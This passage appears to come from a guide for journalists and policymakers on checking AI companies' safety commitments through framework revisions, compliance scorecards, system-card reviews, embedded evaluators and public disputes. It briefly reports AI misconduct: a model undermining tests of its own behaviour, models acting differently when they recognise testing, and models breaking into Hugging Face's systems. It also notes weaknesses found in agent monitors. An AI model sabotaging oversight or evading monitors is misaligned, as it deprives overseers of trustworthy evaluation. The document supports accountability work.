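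Readers can work through 15 blocks of edits in a few minutes. But a redline of version 3.0, a complete rewrite, would probably have shown most of the old text crossed out and most of the new text underlined, so readers would have had to match the 69 old commitments to their replacements themselves. Only nine of the 69 survived without a material change.

A list of changes is easier to use but depends on the company's judgement about what to include. On its page of past versions, Anthropic described version 3.1 as containing two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Both this description and Zhu's count of five material changes could be fair, since Zhu's definition sets no minimum size. But if a company had to list only material changes and could decide which changes were material, it might have listed none of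 the five. A rule requiring companies to list material changes would therefore need a definition of "material" like Zhu's.

Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty automatically. A redline would record every change, but it wouldn't state whether each one strengthened or weakened a commitment, which is what non-experts most need to know. It would be better to require both a redline and a list of changes. Ordinary readers could use the list to see where to look, and a watchdog could check it against the redline for omissions. If a company rewrote its whole policy, it could add a table showing where each old commitment had gone. Companies and critics would still disagree about whether some changes were improvements. For example, Anthropic might reasonably have called it an improvement when it replaced a rule that tied full assessments to a model's growth with a promise of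 risk reports every three to six months. If the table showed the old and new texts side by side, readers could judge for themselves.

Anthropic already does something similar for its safety roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets rather than firm commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of former goals, with dates and an explanation of what happened. For example, the entry for a goal on testing safeguards, set in February 2026, gives its full text, its target date, the date the company says it met the goal and the date the goal left the roadmap. A similar archive for commitments would take the staff who write the revisions a modest amount of work.

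Until developers provide this, readers can make their own redline by running two versions from Zhu's collection through a word processor's comparison tool. A non-expert could start by searching the result for deleted numbers and for places where "will" has become "may". That search would catch the loss of Google DeepMind's "2x" but miss an exception added in a new footnote. For example, a new footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework says that models derived from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and OpenAI's changelog does not mention it.

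## Scorecards that compare promises with the public record

A reader who has found the right version of a commitment can compare it with what the company did. Several groups have done this for many companies at once. They split each pledge into questions, look for answers in the public record and turn them into a percentage or a grade. Their scorecards save other people a lot of work, but the scores depend heavily on how the scorers treat a company that has published nothing.

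### Thirty questions about eight pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, report on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and support the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

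In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on these promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analyses.

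One indicator concerns what red-teaming covers. The companies promised to "give significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The researchers found that Amazon described repeated red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but they found no evidence of tests for self-copying or the effects of tool use, so Amazon scored 0. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. Because the indicator is scored yes or no, a company that documents four of the five subjects gets the same score as one that documents none.

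The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple came last with four (13.3%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The only indicator that no company met was supporting initiatives to help citizens understand the technology.

Reporters should take care when quoting the figure for model weights, because the results section of the published paper gives 22.9% instead of 17%. The gap equals exactly the three scoring points that Palantir receives in the score table of the Wang and colleagues preprint. The published text lists Palantir among the companies with zero, which fits the 17% figure. A non-expert could find this discrepancy by adding up a column, because the researchers released every score.

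Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). If each gave a point about half the time, they would have agreed by chance on about half the scores, so their agreement was only moderate. The whole team then discussed the 117 disagreements. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a main source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies publish.

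### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero if they found nothing, or if they found a document but judged it insufficient. For ten of Adobe's 19 zeros, they noted only that they had found no relevant evidence. They gave a reason for each of the other nine. For example, they knew that Adobe red-teamed its image generator, Firefly, but couldn't tell which risks the testing covered.

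A low score may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies may also have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed description of how they protect model weights could help someone steal them, and companies may lack permission to reveal what they have shared with a government. The researchers could also have missed documents, because companies often put them in hard-to-find parts of their websites or take them down.

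There are also good reasons for the rule. It treats every company alike, and a company can raise its score by publishing evidence. If scorers gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, a company that admitted a weakness would score lower than one that hid it. The need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse silence either, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which reveals little that would help a thief.

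A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when companies normally advertise it. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies reward people for reporting flaws, and that 45 of those 50 advertise the rewards, since nobody can claim a reward they haven't heard of. Only five of the 55 silent companies (9%) would then offer rewards. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 have a programme to catch insiders who steal model weights, but only ten of them mention it. Of the 90 silent companies, 40 (44%) would have one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a zero for rewards is much stronger evidence of an unkept promise than a zero for security. On the actual scorecard, the average for rewarding outside reports was 34.4%, and half the companies scored zero.

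Another doubt is whether the pledges covered the flagship models that the researchers scored. The version announced in July 2023 covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed the leaders could argue that it had promised nothing for its flagship model. The September version was broader and covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

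When a company hasn't said whether it ran a test, a reporter can sometimes find out by asking. For the 2024 news article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Transformer asked Meta whether it tested its models for self-copying. A spokesperson said Meta did not specifically test for it, but did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. Meta's score of zero for red-teaming coverage therefore reflects a real gap in its testing, at least at that time.

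### Points that came too easily

The scores can also be too generous. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because companies with no audio or image models received full marks. They each got four points, as many as Apple earned in total, for a promise that didn't apply to them.

When a pledge was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the pledge. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

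The pledge to reward people for reporting flaws has a similar problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a programme could arguably satisfy it while excluding many problems with the models themselves. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but all three still earned the point for including AI systems in their existing programmes.

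OpenAI's 83.3% is therefore the share of indicators with public evidence of at least a minimal effort, not the share of promises it kept.

### The Seoul pledge

A company's silence is much easier to interpret when the company promised to publish something. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the AI summit in France in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, so any company that had published nothing by then had missed the deadline, whatever it was doing in private.

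The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades also reflect the quality of the documents, and the group criticised vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

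Non-experts can check whether a company has published a safety framework, even if they don't know enough to judge its quality. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks included ten of the original 16 signatories. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Anyone can compare the two lists in a few minutes, though a reporter should also ask the six companies whether METR missed anything.

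The two tests can give different results for the same company. Meta and xAI were on METR's list by December, but the Midas Project had found in February that they fell short on at least part of the pledge. A headline about a company's grade should make clear whether the grade is for publishing a framework or for doing everything the company promised in Seoul.

### Writing to the companies

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Like safety frameworks, the accord was a set of voluntary promises that outsiders had no way to check, though it doesn't cover the severe risks those frameworks address. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assesses how the signatories followed through on the accord's eight commitments. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, used the companies'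 replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website, and their replies to its own letter.

About 85% of the companies gave the senator some information, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may find a senator harder to ignore. The center also wrote last, after many companies had already made a statement, and Google's reply on the election accord just pointed to its existing update. The companies that answered the senator covered only 75% of their commitments on average.

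The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) uses four ratings: "met", "partially met", "not met or no information provided", and "not applicable". The last rating avoids giving companies points for commitments that don't apply to them, as the White House scores did. The center did not expect Arm, which designs computer processors, to have a policy on deceptive election content. But the third rating doesn't distinguish unmet commitments from missing information, and 65.5% of those ratings went to companies that had submitted no report.

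The ratings also depended on how much detail a company gave. On the accord's website, Google wrote that it supported media literacy efforts, and the center rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its reply to the senator, Google mentioned a €25 million investment and information panels on several services, and the center rated the same commitment as met. The center used the better rating in its overall results. It accepted every claim as true, so it labelled the top rating "per self-report".

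The center's letter to Amazon also asked about the White House commitments, so Amazon's reply can be compared with the public record that Wang and colleagues searched. They had found no evidence that Amazon used outsiders for red-teaming. In the reply, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company had worked with other firms on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and deception by models. The reply arrived four weeks after the researchers' cut-off date, and working with other firms on methods may not amount to the independent red-teaming that Amazon had promised. Still, the reply gave a reporter a specific claim to follow up. Schrantz did not mention self-copying, so that question remained open.

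### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports and tests by other researchers. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five replied.

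Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas that suited their expertise. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas. It publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed or trace a grade back to one indicator.

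Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A small difference in score can decide a grade. xAI scored 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-.

The index covers much more than kept promises. Its indicators include scores on safety tests, military work, whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so a company can score lower for declining to do something it never promised. When the index does cover a promise, the evidence may come from the company itself. For the Seoul commitments, the grading sheet describes Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", citing the company's survey response. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify such claims and has to assume they are truthful.

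The survey produced some unflattering answers. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law now requires developers to report critical ones. It was also the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to internal use, saying that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. The reviewers criticised that practice, and unless graders also mark down companies that refuse to answer, such criticism gives companies a reason to leave surveys blank.

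Reviewers sometimes treated missing evidence differently. When they assessed whistleblower protections at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation. The institute left out the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough to judge it. This avoids marking any company down unfairly, but readers learn nothing about an important promise.

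### Weakened pledges to pause

The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's finding is well supported for Anthropic, which replaced its pause commitment in version 3.0, and for Meta, which now allows "high" risk models to be released with sufficient safeguards.

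The evidence of a dropped promise to halt development is weaker for OpenAI. The reviewer pointed to the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, but the same framework still calls for a halt at the Critical level. A reporter could say only that OpenAI has made its safeguards more conditional.

Anthropic still came first overall and led five of the six areas. The index mainly compares companies' practices with one another and with the reviewers' standards, so a company can withdraw an important promise and keep the top grade. Someone who wants to know whether a company keeps its word should read the reviewers' comments as well as the grade.

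Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes an objection from Mistral, which came last in the index. Mistral said the index penalises open models such as its own, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can examine these models, and businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. Mistral added that it was risky to let a few companies decide in private what was safe for everyone else.

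The objection has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once they have the weights. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026 after signing the Seoul commitments, or why it didn't answer the survey. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored low but above Mistral.

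Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This may affect how much weight the reviewers give the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong. A reader who cares more about privacy than about loss of control could use the same grading sheets and rank the companies differently.

### Why the rankings differ

The White House scores and the AI Safety Index have four companies in common.

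| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | AI Safety Index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |

The order is the same except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. OpenAI led by only one point on the White House commitments. Anthropic earned none of the three points for the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, while OpenAI earned two for supporting research and education. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead 24 to 23 out of a possible 27 points.

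The researchers counted every indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, mattered more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. Counting each of the eight commitments equally instead would help OpenAI, which would score 85% to Anthropic's 77%. The evidence is the same under each set of weights, so neither company's first place on the White House commitments means much.

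Anthropic also received the highest grade from the Midas Project and the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment of framework texts. Those two scorecards and the AI Safety Index give a lot of weight to detailed safety documents, which Anthropic publishes. The White House commitments also cover education, privacy and climate research.

The scores differ because the two scorecards use different standards. A company could earn a point on a White House commitment for a minimal step, while the index's reviewers asked whether its practices were good enough for the risks involved. OpenAI can therefore meet 83% of the indicators on one and get a C on the other, and both results can be accurate, even for the same conduct.

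The scorecards may agree on the rest of the order partly because both rely mainly on what companies publish, which favours companies that publish a lot. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% on the White House commitments, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself helped them earn up to two points, worth 6.7 percentage points, so it doesn't explain most of the gap. The members may have behaved better or had more staff to document what they did.

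### Whether a newsroom or legislative office could repeat them

The scorecards need very different amounts of work. For the White House commitments, four researchers reviewed hundreds of documents, and two of them supplied a source and a quotation for every score. If each score took ten minutes, those two would have needed 160 hours between them before the team discussed any disagreements. A newsroom could rarely spare that much time, but at the same rate one reporter could cover a single company's 30 indicators in about five hours. The reporter could also build on the search scripts and sources that the researchers have published.

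Checking most of those indicators takes more patience than technical training. A non-expert can check whether a company pays for reports of flaws or says who may access its model weights. Other indicators require judgement about the field. For instance, the researchers decided that Adobe's work on fairness did not count as AI safety research, but a newcomer might reasonably have decided otherwise.

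The AI Safety Index would be much harder to repeat. It needs staff to prepare the evidence and specialists willing to grade it, and more than six weeks passed between the survey and the final date for evidence. But a newsroom can use the index without repeating it, because the grading sheets and survey answers are public. A reporter can look up one indicator, follow it to the original document and check whether the company has changed anything since June.

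The Brennan Center's inquiry is the easiest to copy. On December 18, 2024, the center emailed a letter to the companies' press offices and named contacts, asking for replies by January 16. It published its analysis on February 13, eight weeks after sending the letter. The letter asked each company to list the specific actions it had taken under each numbered commitment, with links, and writing it required no knowledge of machine learning. A legislative office could send the same letter and would probably get more replies, judging by the response to Senator Warner.

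Anyone who copies the method should use more precise categories, because a zero can mean that the company said it did not do something, did not answer, or answered too vaguely to judge. A newsroom could report these findings separately, add "does not apply" where appropriate, and print the company's reply next to each result. It should also write the criteria before reading the replies and have two people apply them independently. The table would be less striking than a list of grades, but readers could see which promises a company had failed to keep and which it had declined to discuss.

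## Whether outsiders can confirm published test results

Scorecards can show that a company published its test results, but whether a commitment to act at a capability threshold takes effect depends on the results themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these "if-then commitments". To find out whether a model reached the threshold, an outsider could try to repeat the tests in the system card, look for results from independent evaluators, or rely on a reviewer who has seen the company's internal records.

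### One system card under review

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents the main findings of a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory. The researchers compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

Researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods. Others needed a very large computing budget or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. The researchers found similar practices across the industry.

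An outsider who gives the same model the same questions might still get a different score than the company did. OpenAI says that performance now depends partly on the "harness", the setup through which a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Suppose a company reports 80% on a hacking test and an outsider gets 60%. The company may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have built a worse harness. A reporter couldn't tell which without details of both harnesses.

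When Simula published its findings, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun any of the tests for a time, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide in response to a US export-control directive.

The most serious finding by Simula's researchers was that Anthropic's card reported declines in Mythos 5's safety quietly, under a reassuring headline, and made the model look better than the evidence justified. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula's researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

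In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This can be true even if the institute is right, because Anthropic was summarising an automated assessment of many behaviours and the institute's sevenfold figure concerns one. But someone who read only that sentence wouldn't learn that one behaviour had become much worse. A reporter should quote the two rates as well as the ratio, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

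Simula's researchers also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with others and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions during training and so scores too high. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contaminated data.

One of Simula's criticisms concerns a safeguard that Anthropic soon changed. The first version of the card described a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which switches the user to an Opus model. The criticism therefore applies to the first version of the card.

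### Five kinds of claim and the evidence behind them

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) divides published safety claims into five types. For each type, it lists what an independent researcher would need to evaluate the claim and what is usually missing.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed | What developers usually withhold |
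|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful requests | The requests, the method of judging answers, the scoring rules and the exact model version | The requests, the instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of alignment training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the testing process and a copy of the model from before | The scoring model and the testing process |
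| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The testing procedure, the threshold and the reason for it, and the scope of the tests | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and a copy of the model | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
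| Summary of risk | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and methods of the evaluation, the assessors' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear account of the methods, and access for independent testers |

The red-team summary matters most for safety frameworks because a company makes the same kind of claim when it says that a model has not reached a capability threshold. If the company withholds both the test procedure and the reason for the threshold, an outsider can confirm only that it made the claim.

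Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. The last column of the table is their judgement of common practice, not a count. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives firmer evidence on one subject by comparing developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Every report missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of how testers tried to get the model's best performance, or specific conditions that would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Companies may have improved their reports since, but outsiders can't check a conclusion without knowing what would prove it wrong, however much else the company publishes.

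Even with full disclosure, outsiders would find it hard to confirm that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, though they can sometimes prove that it has. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. If testers get a model to break into a well-defended network, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they may have tested it badly. The difficulty is growing because models more often recognise that they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report, and may behave differently when they do.

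Safeguards also make published test results harder for outsiders to confirm. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must test models both before and after adding safety measures. The first test shows what the model can do, and the second shows whether the safeguards work. A member of the public can try only the released version. If it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, they can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards. Some evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, have tested versions with the refusals removed, but they needed the developer's cooperation.

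### Good and bad reasons for withholding evidence

Developers have real reasons for keeping some of this material private. Test questions about making a biological weapon, along with the answers used for scoring, could help someone make one. People could also reuse jailbreaks from a published list of those that worked. Publishing test questions can also make the test unreliable, since the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic adds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

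These reasons apply to some items in the table more than others. An attacker would learn little from the assessors' qualifications, the number of attempts the model had at each task, or the reason for setting a threshold where it is. Security is therefore not a good explanation for every omission, and readers can ask about each missing item separately.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for how much authors must disclose about a test to support a claim. Authors would normally publish everything needed to rerun the test. If that would be dangerous, independent experts would examine the material in confidence, and the authors would publish a summary and explain what they had left out. If even confidential review were impossible, the authors could describe what they had done, but they couldn't use the result to claim that a model was below a threshold or safe to release.

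The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Companies publish their own system cards, so no conference can impose the rule on system cards. Companies might also avoid the conference if its rules became stricter. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers have learned something about the claim. A journalist can apply the same reasoning to a system card by asking whether anyone independent has seen the withheld evidence, and reporting the claim more cautiously if nobody has.

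Outside scrutiny has not made safety test results fully checkable, even for the most open companies. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and another British research centre published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative case they could observe. Yet Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

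### How companies respond to outside findings

Independent evaluations are more useful to the public if readers can see what the company did about them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contain 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

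The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning they pointed to a possible safety hazard of a kind covered by developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

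The result shows that for 86% of the findings, a reader could not confirm from the company's own statements that it had dealt with a serious problem. As with the zeros on the White House scorecard, this doesn't mean that companies ignored those findings. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies could make their responses easier to confirm, with little effort, by listing outside findings in the next system card with the action taken on each.

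The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal arrangements for responding to findings and following them up, like those in food safety, transport and finance.

There is even less evidence on whether companies comply with their frameworks as a whole. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and no standard audit existed. The first obstacle will disappear with time. A standard audit would help with the scarcity of public information, since an auditor could use information that companies don't publish.

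### How an independent compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an audit could work. An outside organisation would assess whether a company was following its own framework, not whether the framework was good enough, so a company that had promised very little could pass easily. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper appeared.

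The reviewer would first have to turn the framework into measures that can be checked. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. The company could name two people to monitor the safety case, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would test a random selection of such measures and record whether the company had implemented each one. Someone with no technical training could understand these yes-or-no results, but a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

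Vague promises cause the reviewer as much trouble as they cause the public. If a framework calls for outside advice "as appropriate", the reviewer must either find an internal document that explains when advice is appropriate or report that they can't determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review of very vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise.

What the reviewer can establish depends on what the company lets it see.

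| Kind of information | Examples | What it can help establish | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | System cards, organisation charts, board minutes | Who is supposed to make decisions | Public to medium |
| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | Whether the required procedures exist | Low to medium |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching people work | Whether staff follow the procedures | Low to high |
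| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring systems | Whether the safeguards and results are as described | Mostly high |

Most of the dated records needed to check OpenAI's halt clause are technical. Board minutes might show when leaders discussed a halt, but not whether training stopped.

Homewood and colleagues assess six kinds of reviewer. The big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths. The most thorough option combines an accounting firm with specialists.

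Companies also decide whether to say nothing about a review, announce that it took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the actions they plan to take. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm examines only structural information and the company announces the review. In the "comprehensive" version, the reviewers examine all four kinds of information, and the company publishes a summary and gives detailed results privately to governments and major customers. Under either version, the company could truthfully say that it had been "independently reviewed". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

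A reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and employees may hold back information because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a successful launch. Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce these risks by vetting reviewers and logging the files they open, but these precautions take time and money.

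### Evaluators inside the companies

Since 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside AI companies with access to staff and internal systems. The main reason, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testing a finished model can't reveal the many risks that depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure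 data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither exercise was a compliance review, but both companies have since promised broader access. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and said METR would publish its results. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) writes that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

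Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The weaknesses METR found in March show that it can produce unwelcome results. But a company usually wants to hear about a security flaw, and may be much less happy to read that it broke a promise.

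Legislation may make reviews less dependent on companies' goodwill. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the section of its AI law on safety frameworks. California's legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

A non-expert can check who carried out a published review, who paid for it, how long it lasted and which systems it covered, if the reviewer discloses this. The reader must still trust that the company handed over the relevant records, that employees spoke freely and that the reviewer interpreted the evidence competently. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly, which would reduce the amount of interpretation. Readers could then compare those claims with the company's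 framework and notice any that were missing.

Readers also have to trust the company's redactions, because they can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a dangerous recipe or an embarrassing fact. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the company remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, while the outside evaluator keeps control of the text and states whether each removal affects the conclusions. Readers still wouldn't know what was removed, but they would have an outsider's judgment of whether it mattered.

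## Disputes in which outsiders tried to check a commitment

Only a few evaluators have worked inside AI companies, so an outsider who suspects a breach usually has to build a case from published documents and wait for the company to reply. Four such disputes reached the press in 2025 and 2026. One was about a Google safety report released after the model it described, two about OpenAI's compliance with SB 53, and one about a deadline xAI missed.

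### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the Seoul commitments, Google promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in those assessments. The UK government's text also commits companies to "publicly report model or system capabilities", but sets no deadline.

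Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. It labelled the model "experimental" but within days had offered it to hundreds of millions of free users. The table combines the timelines in a TIME article and in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background note from the activist group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Released the model with no safety report |
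| April 3 | Said it had already run safety tests and would publish a model card (its name for a system card) at the production launch |
| April 9 | Did not answer a reporter's direct questions about the UK AI Security Institute's role |
| April 16 | Published a short card that did not mention outside testing |
| April 28 | Published a 17-page update that mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
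| August 29 | Named several testers, and said the institute had received the model only after its release |

On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had gone back on promises it made at Seoul and at the White House. On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) lists their three requests: that Google define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

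Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI". Nolan's article includes this statement but not Google's admission to TIME about the timing. Someone who read only that article could easily have assumed that the institute tested the model before the public could use it.

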